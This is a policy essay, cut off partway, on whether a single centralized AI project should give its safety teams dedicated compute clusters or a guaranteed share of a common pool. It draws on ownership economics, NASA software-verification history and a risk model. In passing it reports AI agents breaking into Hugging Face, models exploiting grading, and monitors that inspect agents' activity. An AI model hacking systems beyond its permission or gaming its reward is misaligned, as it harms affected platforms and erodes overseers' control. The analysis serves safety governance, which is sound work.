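# Dedicated clusters or guaranteed shares: how a single AI project could allot computing power to its safety teams

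## What safety teams need compute for, and the ways to allot it

AI companies use large numbers of specialized chips to train, run and study their models. This computing capacity is called compute, and it is usually counted in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Engineers connect chips into clusters, with links fast enough for all the chips to work on one job. Compute is expensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, more than on any other operating expense, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

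Development teams and safety teams both want these chips. Development teams train stronger models and improve training methods. Safety teams research alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight), test models for dangerous abilities or behavior, and monitor them. At present, both kinds of team work inside several competing companies, and each company divides its own chips between them.

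A single project would replace those companies with one centralized program, national or international, that does all or nearly all frontier AI development in its territory. Proponents tend to compare it to the Manhattan Project or CERN. No such project is publicly known to exist, so evidence on how one might manage its chips has to come from AI companies and other places where many people share computers. One authority would divide all of the project's chips. It could give the safety teams their own hardware or guarantee them a share of a common pool.

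### Why a single authority raises the stakes

Every AI company has to divide its chips, but a single project would leave safety researchers no other source of compute. Today, a researcher who cannot get compute at one company can move to a competitor, or rent chips and study a model whose weights (the numbers a model has learned) are public. In a single project, the same authority would control the chips and probably access to the newest models, including each checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training). A refusal would then be final unless somebody higher up could reverse it. A single project would also have a benefit, because the authority could set compute aside for safety without fearing that a domestic rival would spend its own chips on a stronger model.

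There probably would not be enough computing power for everyone, which makes its division matter more. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, is a small example of an allocating authority. It runs thousands of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, for about 150 researchers. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, the researchers' open requests at any moment are for two to three times as many chips as the institute has available.

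Companies also tend to reassign chips quickly when one line of work gives them up. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put new security restrictions on Astra, a model it suspected of critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, tracked the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In the week after the restrictions, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover one week at one company, and some of the new uses may have been safety work. Still, they suggest that compute won't stay free for safety teams unless a rule reserves it.

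### Four patterns of demand

Testing before a release needs compute in bursts. Evaluators run a new model through many attempts at many tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They cannot do the decisive runs until a near-final checkpoint exists, and they have to finish before the release date. Two hundred chips for one week and twenty chips for ten weeks both come to 33,600 chip-hours, but only the first fits a one-week deadline.

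Public evidence on how tight these deadlines get is thin, and it comes from outsiders. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks among third-party evaluators, who depend on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. Staff inside a single project would not need an invitation, though they would face a release schedule all the same. OpenAI's figures give some idea of how large an internal burst can be. Between July 20 and August 6, 2026, most of the compute in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. (It was a majority of a reduced total, since OpenAI had paused much of its other training.)

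Interpretability and alignment experiments need longer runs. To work out what happens inside a model, interpretability researchers record its internal activity over large amounts of text, and often train a second network to break that activity into recognizable parts. Alignment researchers retrain a model in several ways and compare how the versions behave. This work can usually wait a day to start, but interruptions are more damaging because a run that stops loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

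Some alignment work has no dedicated chips and runs on the same ones that make the model stronger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying the company's core alignment techniques, such as rewarding honesty and discouraging tricks that exploit the grading, across more stages of the reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models. Anyone writing a rule that counts "safety compute" will have to decide how to treat these shared chips.

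Monitoring is constant. OpenAI widened its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Detectors now inspect the monitored model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity.

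OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors, though the percentage varies a great deal between workloads. It covers only monitored work. OpenAI requires monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and for all tool use by Astra. The company has said it will not bill customers for the overhead, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). A live monitor cannot wait in a queue for chips, because without them the monitored job must either stop or run unmonitored.

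The newest demand for compute comes from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in place of human labor. In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of agent work a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by a human. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported daily use of up to $23,000 among top researchers. The growth fits the estimate in Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

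At $2,400 a day, 250 working days come to $600,000 per researcher. This figure can't be used as a safety team's budget, because customer prices presumably exceed what the chips cost OpenAI and the data combine safety and development researchers. Agents also still need people. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Still, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, as OpenAI pointed out, so a safety team's chips partly determine how much staff it has. A team that can run agents all day will get more done than a team of the same size and skill that can't.

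### Monitoring compute and research compute

A promise of compute "for safety" may cover monitoring, research or both, and its value can depend on which it covers. Suppose a single project with 1,000 chips promises 200 to safety and runs monitored models on 300. At OpenAI's rate, the monitors need another 60 chips, or 6% of the total. If those 60 count toward the promise, 140 remain for research and testing.

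Now suppose the development teams double their use of agents, so that 600 chips do monitored work. Monitoring takes 120 chips and leaves 80 for everything else the safety teams do. The authority has kept its promise in full, but safety research has still lost more than 40% of its capacity because of a decision the development teams made.

It therefore seems better to take the compute for monitoring from the allocation of the work being monitored, and to keep any safety allocation for research and testing. Development teams would then have a reason to argue for less monitoring, since it would use their own compute, so someone else would need to set the standard. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for logging how companies use their chips, likewise lists monitoring as a type of workload separate from research and development. The distinction also helps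 avoid confusing the 20% monitoring overhead with OpenAI's unrelated 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to alignment research.

### Five arrangements for 1,000 chips

In this example, the project again has 1,000 chips, and the 200 cover only safety research and testing. On an ordinary day, the safety teams want 250 chips and the development teams want 700, including those for monitoring. The other 50 are idle capacity, meaning they are available but unused. During a shortage, when teams want more compute than exists, the development teams want 1,100 chips to prepare a release and the safety teams want 300 to test a new model. The arrangements below are ordered from the least control for the safety teams to the most.

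**Case-by-case requests.** All teams draw on a common pool of compute controlled by one authority. A safety team asks for chips whenever it has a job to run, but it isn't entitled to any. In a shortage it may still do very well if the authority thinks the tests matter most. It could also do well under a mechanical rule. If the authority cut every request in the same proportion, the safety teams would get about 214 chips. But every team would soon learn to ask for more than it needs.

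**A guaranteed share.** The authority promises a fraction of the common pool, here 20%, without assigning particular machines. It can measure the share as a quota, the number of chips a team may use at once in a shared cluster, or as a budget of chip time over some period. With a monthly budget, the safety teams are due 200 chips for 30 days, or 6,000 chip-days. The authority could give them 50 chips for the first ten days and 275 for the other twenty and still keep its promise, but a release test due on day ten would have run on a quarter of the chips its planners expected. A quota isn't averaged over time, but if other teams' jobs already fill the cluster, the safety teams must wait for those jobs to end.

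**A share with priority and preemption.** A team with priority can use the pool before others when capacity is short. With preemption, the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) stops a running job so that one with a stronger claim can use its chips. Cloud companies sell access that can be preempted. Together AI's *Introducing preemptible compute* describes chips offered at half the normal rate to customers who accept that the company may take them back, with a five-minute window to wind down. In a single project, development jobs could borrow unused chips from the safety share on similar terms. Priority loses its value if too many people hold it. Under an earlier scheduler at Ai2, every scheduled job eventually carried the "high" setting.

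With a **reserved partition of a shared cluster**, the authority sets aside 200 particular chips and sets the scheduler to send only safety jobs there. The safety teams can start work without interrupting anyone. If the chips are next to each other, they can also handle a single large job, which 200 scattered chips may not handle well. But the project's operators still run the machines and can change which chips are reserved by editing a setting.

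With a **dedicated cluster**, the safety teams control the hardware. They decide what runs on it, in what order, and whether to lend chips to others when they have some to spare. They have to ask for anything beyond their own 200 chips. They also need someone else to give them the newest checkpoint of the model they are meant to test.

| Arrangement | Ordinary day (safety teams want 250) | Shortage (safety teams want 300) | How the authority could take the chips back |
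|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case requests | No entitlement; 250 in practice | No entitlement; anything from 0 to 300 | Turn down the request |
| Guaranteed share | 200 on average; 250 in practice | 200 on average, perhaps too late | Delay delivery or lower the percentage |
| Share with priority and preemption | 200 on demand; 250 in practice | 200 within minutes; the other 100 wait in the queue | Change the priority rules |
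| Reserved partition | 200 particular chips; 250 in practice | 200 at once; the other 100 wait in the queue | Change the scheduler's settings |
| Dedicated cluster | 200 chips of their own; 250 if others lend 50 | 200 at once; more only if others lend | Get the safety teams' consent or openly overrule them |

As long as everyone follows the rules, preemption, a partition and a dedicated cluster all provide the same 200 chips in the shortage, within a few minutes of one another. The case for ownership therefore has to rest on the last column, which covers how hard it is to change the rules and who would notice.

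### What organizations do now

Published accounts of current practice point mostly toward pooling. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its first public sale of shares, described a "proprietary orchestration layer," Forlini reported. This software decides which workloads run on which of four families of chips, spread over several cloud providers. A common pool needs such software to send each job wherever suitable capacity exists. The software doesn't settle whose jobs run first, since the same kind could run a pool with a 20% safety share enforced by preemption or one with no safety share.

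The prospectus also breaks down Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, which was $8.9 billion. Most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the research was safety research. The only hint about who decides is secondhand. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, the interviewer mentions having heard of a daily meeting about who should get compute and why. That sounds like case-by-case allotment, at least for a time.

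OpenAI gave safety work something closer to a priority claim in one narrow setting. When it moved its research into more secure computing environments in August 2026, it chose safety and alignment workloads to move first, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused.

Ai2 has tried more of these options than most organizations. Its old scheduler protected a limited number of each team's chips from preemption and let teams use idle chips beyond that limit. Ai2 then gave some important projects exclusive use of whole sets of GPUs. Now it gives out budgets of GPU time, which managers divide among projects in advance according to each project's likely impact. The move from exclusive hardware to budgets is useful evidence for a single project, but the cases differ in an important way. Ai2 was trying to stop researchers from grabbing chips at each other's expense, and it could rely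 on its leadership's judgment to prevent this. Safety teams in a single project might need protection from the leadership when a release is near and the people who set the budgets want the chips for something else.

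## The case for safety teams controlling their own clusters

The most direct way to protect safety teams from the project's own leadership is to give them a dedicated cluster. Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly for this in a single AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes fairly close, though a separate cluster isn't among its seven recommendations. These are for a US government project to build AI that equals or exceeds humans in every cognitive area, and they include a board with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models, and a team that estimates risks separately from the staff who manage them.

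Anyone making the case therefore has to draw on other fields. Part of the argument comes from the economics of ownership, and part from NASA, which has spent decades trying to keep the people who check its software independent of the people who write it. Neither concerns compute, and both differ from it in ways that matter.

### Events that no promise covers

Suppose the authority promises the safety teams 20% of a 1,000-chip pool, and a fault then disables 300 chips. The teams might be due 20% of the remaining 700 (140 chips), or they might still be due 200. Later the project leases a data center abroad, and nobody knows whether the promise covers it. A longer agreement could settle both questions, but events its drafters hadn't imagined would still come up.

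Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of ownership on the gaps in such contracts. A contract gives other people certain listed rights over an asset, and the owner keeps the rest, which Grossman and Hart call the residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether it happens.

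Under a promised share, the authority decides every question the promise left open, possibly just when it most wants the chips for something else. If the safety teams have a dedicated cluster, they decide such questions about their own 200 chips.

In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership matters because it affects earlier investment, not because it determines who would get the chips in a shortage. Two managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment, such as effort or preparation, that is too complex to write into the contract. Once events have made the important decisions clear, the managers can renegotiate freely, so they put the assets to the best available use whoever owns them. But ownership changes how they split the gains, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

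In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef then gets half of the 240, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

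A safety team might spend months writing tests that are useless without 200 chips at the right moment. If it expects to bargain for those chips, it may write smaller tests or choose research that needs little compute. The loss wouldn't appear in usage records, because the team would never ask for the chips. This is probably the best argument for safety teams owning their clusters, since the problem could arise even under an authority that grants every request it receives, if the teams don't trust it to continue.

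The same theory limits the argument. Hart (2017) points out in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that the distortion disappears when the parties can write the investment itself into the contract. A project could come fairly close to this by promising a safety team 200 chips for the week before release if it builds specified tests. Open-ended alignment research is much harder to specify in advance, so ownership would add more there. The development teams also lose whatever control the safety teams gain, and they may prepare less as a result. And the model assumes that the parties can bargain freely, which is doubtful inside a project, where teams can't normally pay one another. A development team with an urgent job could offer chips next month in exchange for chips now, but if no trade is possible, the safety teams' chips may sit unused.

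A larger difficulty is that the property-rights argument supports a dedicated cluster only if somebody outside the project head's control can enforce the safety teams' claim to it. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, so if the head can command both the safety cluster and the development cluster, the head owns both in the theory's terms. Two departments of one project generally can't take a dispute to court, as two companies can over a printing press. Grossman and Hart also explain that a company that buys its supplier can't credibly promise to interfere only when interference would help, because the powers it has bought are the ones nobody could list in advance. The head of a single project can't credibly make that promise either.

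### Asking for chips and taking them away

A dedicated cluster might still help even if the safety team doesn't fully own it, because the team keeps the chips by default. Anyone who wants them has to give an order, and the team will notice. A safety team with a share has to submit its jobs and wait, and a refusal can take the form of a week's delay or a low priority setting that nobody remembers choosing.

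A visible cut can provoke opposition, as happened with the software-checking facility that NASA funds in Fairmont, West Virginia. *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*, a local newspaper article by Beard, reports that President Trump's budget request for 2026 would have cut the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. The budget documents listed the facility's funding separately, so outsiders could see the cut coming. The newspaper questioned NASA about it, and a senator and a representative from West Virginia worked to preserve the money.

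Most of the facility's funding comes from a larger account for safety, security and mission services. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $2,118.3 million for that account, and Congress enacted about $3,000 million, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service (2026). These totals don't show how much the facility received, so they can't prove that publicity saved it. Still, a senator seems very unlikely to intervene because a job waited an extra week in a queue.

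An order to weaken oversight can succeed even when it is visible. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA strengthened its system of review boards, which evaluate programs at major milestones. A separate office with its own staff managed the boards. In 2015, NASA's associate administrator disbanded that office with a single memorandum and gave its role to the directorates and centers responsible for the missions (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025).

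Leaders can also act before people who might object can respond. The House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026) reported that NASA began carrying out the proposed 2026 cuts months before Congress voted on them, often without a paper trail. The account is partisan, and NASA's leaders repeatedly denied making the cuts early, but it draws on internal emails and a recording of a meeting. One case involves a headquarters office that independently oversaw NASA's work buying satellites for NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Within two months of the budget request, the office's staff learned that it would close, and half of them soon left NASA. Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts in January 2026, too late to undo some of the damage.

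A single AI project would probably be more secretive than NASA. It might have no local reporters following it and only a few legislators allowed to know what it does. The change of default would then be worth much less, unless the people who could see an order to take the cluster had a duty to report it and somebody to report it to.

### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have long practiced independent verification and validation. Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, publishes the current edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for this work. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a study of the space shuttle's software, defines three kinds of independence.

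Technical independence means the checkers did not help build the system and form their own view of the problem. They should also have their own test tools where practical, since a shared tool can hide the same error from developers and checkers. Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a separate organization and decide what to test, how, and when, within the overall schedule. Financial independence means someone outside the development program controls their budget, so the program can't divert their funds or use money to pressure them.

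Compute is a large part of an AI safety team's budget. A team that has its own managers and writes its own tests still lacks financial independence if the people running the training program decide how many chips it gets. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center similarly reported to the center's director, not to the shuttle program, but got part of its money from that program. The National Academies therefore judged the office managerially independent but not financially independent. A dedicated cluster would give safety teams much of the financial independence they lack, although they would still need money for salaries, electricity and replacement chips.

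NASA's separate facility grew out of the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Reviewers later found that the company that developed the shuttle's software had also verified it. In 1988 the National Research Council recommended giving verification to organizations outside the shuttle program. Congress then directed $10 million toward a facility, which opened in Fairmont in 1994. By late 2003 its work had become an agency-level program sponsored by the safety office at headquarters, according to a report by the NASA IV&V Facility.

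The board that investigated the Columbia accident applied similar reasoning to engineering decisions. In 2003 it recommended that an independent technical authority be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that those who could refuse a waiver would not depend for funding on those requesting it. The authority would not be responsible for schedule or program cost.

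This recommendation is good support for keeping control of safety compute away from anyone with a release date to meet, but weaker support for separate hardware, because it concerned who supplies the money and gives the orders. A guaranteed share could also satisfy the recommendation if someone outside the development program set the share's size and could enforce it.

A separate facility also costs money that could pay for more checking. In the 2013 fiscal year NASA spent $37.5 million on its verification program, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). About a third of that, $12.3 million, went to running the facility and the program. NASA paid $3.41 million that year to operate and maintain the original building, which housed about 47 of the program's staff in 2014. Rent for two floors next door, which housed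 about 144 contractors, was roughly $556,000.

In 2014 NASA identified 17 projects that needed independent verification but had money for only 13. The other four had to accept the software risks or find other ways to reduce them. According to NASA's software handbook, the agency's engineering rules require program managers to arrange independent verification for certain categories of major project. In 2014, however, NASA's guidance allowed waivers when the money ran out.

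Independent checkers also need information from the people they check. In a separate audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of its software projects, so the facility couldn't identify every project that might need its attention. An AI safety team could likewise have plenty of chips but no copy of the model it needs to test.

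### Keeping tests away from developers

The operators of a shared cluster can usually read the job names, files and logs that a safety test leaves there, and the development teams may be able to as well. Developers who know the test can train the model on similar tasks. They can also spoil the test unintentionally by choosing the checkpoint that scores best. If ten equally unsafe checkpoints each have an independent 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

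A cluster with its own administrators would make it easier to keep the tasks, grading and intermediate scores away from developers. The National Academies' advice about separate tools addresses a related concern, that developers and checkers can share a blind spot. That advice is about ordinary software, which doesn't learn from the tests people run on it, so the risk of tuning to a test is arguably greater for AI models.

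However, secrecy depends on who can read the files, and a project can restrict that in a common pool by encrypting test materials and limiting access to logs. A dedicated cluster also can't keep a test secret if the safety team gives developers a detailed score after every attempt. Separate hardware still seems modestly useful, because fewer people need administrator access and none of them has to work for the development teams.

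Separation from developers can also slow the work. The Air Force told the National Academies' committee that independent checkers had caught errors others would have missed, but that findings took longer to reach developers the further the checkers were from day-to-day development. The committee recommended that managerially independent checkers report to developers and management at the same time. In an AI project, the safety team could keep its test questions to itself and still report a dangerous result the same day.

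Separate hardware also makes long studies easier to plan. If each week carried a 5% chance that another team would take the chips, a twelve-week study would have a 54% chance of running uninterrupted. Saving checkpoints would reduce the lost work, but the team still couldn't promise a finishing date. A reserved partition would remove the same uncertainty as long as leadership respected the reservation.

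### What the project's head would still control

The most serious objection is that the head of the project may command the safety teams as well as the development teams. The head may also control the electricity, network, building and staff that the cluster needs.

Hart and Moore's work gives a reason to worry about dividing chips, power and network connections between owners. In another version of their example, the yacht consists of a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, anyone who wants to use the yacht must bargain with both. Giving both parts to one owner removes some of this bargaining and makes people more willing to invest. Chips are similarly useless without power or a network connection, so a safety team that owns only the chips could face the same bargaining problem that ownership was supposed to solve. The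 theory favors putting all three under one owner, which could mean either a common pool or a safety organization with its own power and network.

Staff matter for a similar reason. In Hart's lecture, a power plant buys a coal mine so that the mine's owner can't exploit the plant's dependence on its coal. The purchase achieves little if the mine's manager is irreplaceable, because the manager can still demand a high price for cooperating. Likewise, the safety teams have little control over their cluster if only the project's engineers know how to run it and those engineers answer to the project's head.

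*Sudden Management Change at IV&V* (Cowing, 2009), a post on the blog NASA Watch, reported that NASA's chief of safety visited the Fairmont facility in December 2009 and immediately removed its director. One of the facility's engineers seemed glad, so this may have been good management, but it shows that headquarters could change who ran the facility in a day.

Legal title alone wouldn't solve the problem. NASA paid for most of the original Fairmont building, then transferred it to a nonprofit corporation affiliated with West Virginia University. The corporation was going to pay the running costs, but in 1993, before the building was finished, NASA agreed to pay them, and it paid about $82.8 million over the next 20 years. The program inside the building still depended on NASA for its work and money, so the 2026 budget request could propose cutting the facility's funding by two-thirds without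 changing who owned the building.

Safety researchers' access to chips is more secure if a fully separate organization owns them, because the head of an AI company can't reassign them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has run a cluster only for safety researchers, with its own support staff. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100s, an older type of AI chip, that researchers can use for free. But using this cluster gives researchers no right to a company's unreleased models, and in a territory with a single project, an outside organization might not be able to buy new chips at all.

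A separate budget line protects a safety team's running costs, which owning the cluster does not. For 2014, Congress required NASA to provide at least $39.1 million for independent verification, while NASA expected to request only $31 million a year from 2015 to 2018. The agency's head must follow such a minimum, although the legislature has to renew it. A single AI project would probably need to set the minimum in chips or chip-hours, because money is little help to a team that has nowhere else to buy compute.

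The safety cluster would probably need several protections together to withstand a determined project head. A separate legal body would own it, with funding for several years from the legislature or the member governments. That body would hire its own staff, hold its own contracts for power and network access, and have a legal right to each new checkpoint. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed could be given a veto over any transfer of the chips. This would be expensive, and the government that created the body could still abolish it.

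Without these protections, a dedicated cluster is much like a reserved partition, except that taking it back would be more embarrassing. That may deter a project somewhat when a release is near. But most of the stronger protection comes from outside funding and approval, and a government could attach both to a share of a common pool.

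## The case for a guaranteed share of a common pool

The case for a guaranteed share is that it would give safety teams more useful compute than a dedicated cluster would, provided the share can have the same outside protection.

The best argument for a guaranteed share is probably that it grows with the project. Suppose a project has 1,000 chips, promises 20% to safety, and doubles its compute every six months. After 18 months it has 8,000 chips, and the safety teams are due 1,600 of them. A dedicated cluster of 200 chips would by then be 2.5% of the total. The project could keep buying hardware for the cluster, but the safety teams would have to ask for it and win the argument each time. With a guaranteed share, somebody would have to give an order to leave the safety teams behind. A dedicated cluster gives similar protection against having chips taken away, but in a fast-growing project,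 being left behind may be the more common danger.

A guaranteed share only works if the percentage applies to the project's current computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. Chips that OpenAI bought later would not have increased that amount.

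A share also puts the safety teams on the same chips, network and software as the development teams. They can load a checkpoint on the cluster where it was trained, reuse the training code for their own experiments, and rely on the engineers who keep the development runs going. A separate cluster needs its own version of all this, or cooperation from the people who run the development cluster.

Safety teams can also use a share in bursts. With a monthly budget of 6,000 chip-days, a team could use 50 chips for twenty days and 500 for the ten days before a release. A dedicated 200-chip cluster supplies the same total over a 30-day month, but it can't run a 500-chip job unless the team borrows the other 300 chips. Pooling also tends to shorten queues, because teams rarely all peak at once. But a burst before a release depends on the scheduler giving the safety teams priority when everyone else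 wants the chips too.

Finally, the authority can change a percentage faster than it can build or dismantle a data center, and nobody knows how much compute safety will need. One of the main priorities Hastings-Woodhouse lists for a government project is to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans. If an assessment went badly, the authority could promptly raise the safety teams' share. Companies already disagree about what the evidence calls for. Constantin reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

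### How large a share

Several people have proposed minimum shares, but for competing companies rather than a single project. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggested a stricter rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would have the US government require each frontier company to use a minimum share of its compute to serve outside customers, for example 70%, and another for safety research, for example 25%. At those levels, at most 5% would be left for everything else, including training stronger models, so the rule is as much a way to slow development as to support safety research.

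Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. Companies would have to publish all code and outputs from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so they would have little reason to use it to develop secret improvements, and auditors would not have to judge whether a given experiment was really about safety. The government would measure how capable the models were and adjust the minimums accordingly. Lifland and colleagues regard compute shares as an imperfect stand-in for limiting risk itself. They would eventually prefer a legal ceiling on risk, such as 1% existential risk per month, but think it would take longer to prepare and be harder to run competently.

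Publication would work poorly for a single project, because a national program would probably keep most of its work secret and publishing a safety test would reveal it to the development teams. The project could instead show the code and outputs to cleared outside reviewers, but far fewer people could then notice a violation.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) makes a smaller demand. Companies would promise 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for overall AI ability, and more after that. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost that, according to ptd, often goes to safety.

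The score of 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes for simplicity, an AI attack would do as much damage as Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208. ptd concedes that the assumption is inaccurate and that 25% is not enough, but mainly wants a precedent that companies might accept. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a similar trigger without a fixed percentage. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities to safety research or applying existing models.

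These percentages are hard to compare because they are fractions of different totals. If 450 of a project's 1,000 chips serve outside users, a third of the remaining 550 is 183 chips, while 25% of all 1,000 is 250. Either would be a large increase for at least one company. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share of 550 chips would be 33. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that such numbers would probably change if companies coordinated to slow development.

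All of these proposals fix an amount of compute but mostly leave open who would control the machines. A company could meet a 25% minimum with a separate safety cluster, a share of its pool, or some of each. Dean and Larsen, who propose audited disclosure of compute and a cap on capability research, also focus on how much goes to each use. The proposals are good evidence that people want a guaranteed quantity, but not that a pool is better than a cluster.

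### What a safety share could buy

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled what a larger safety share might achieve. In the model, one regulator divides the compute of one AI lab, so the setup is closer to a single project than most work on AI races is. At full speed, 50% of compute goes to capability research (what development teams do), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

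The model begins when AI can do the work of a programmer and ends when it outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and stronger AI systems make research faster. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger grows with each month a capable system is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the lab makes it.

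Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. Gan multiplies the hazard (the chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet) by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 of knowledge halves it. The stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)).

At a 5% share, the teams learn at a rate of 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard in about eight months. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something from studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so quadrupling the share to 20% makes the teams learn only 1.5 times as fast.

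Compute given to safety teams early does more good because what they learn stays useful. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability. Findings from the second month therefore protect against nearly all of it, compared with very little for findings from the seventeenth. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, since there is less of it and the models running on it are weaker.

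The regulator minimizes the chance of catastrophe within two limits. No capability may arrive more than a year late, and customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan then compares several ways of spending that allowance, with customers giving up all the extra compute:

| Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
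| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first three tenths of the capability climb, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the starting figure, an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting figure is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases the spending removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard, so the model is about what share of the danger safety research can remove, however large the danger is.

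That depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another judgment adapted from the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and nothing else about the danger changes, the chance of catastrophe is 98% at full speed, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 97%. The 51% should therefore not persuade anyone who doubts that compute improves safety much.

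A single project may have to take the safety teams' share from capability research, since a secret government program might have few customers. In the model, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the endpoint by about 0.11 months. It also removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers, because safety teams have longer to learn before each new capability arrives. Gan mainly compares how much customers would lose under each source for the same safety. In the baseline, the compute should come from customers if they could use most of the chips that research frees when it finishes. It should come from capability research if that research takes more than 64% of compute at the outset. On Gan's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes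 free users and internal use.

### Promising a share before anyone knows what works

A legislature might hesitate to fix a percentage when nobody knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests the effect of this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive; in others, its lessons partly stop applying to stronger models, or the danger continues after the endpoint. The regulator must choose one constant set of shares for all 13 versions, and Gan compares the result in each with the best constant shares for that version.

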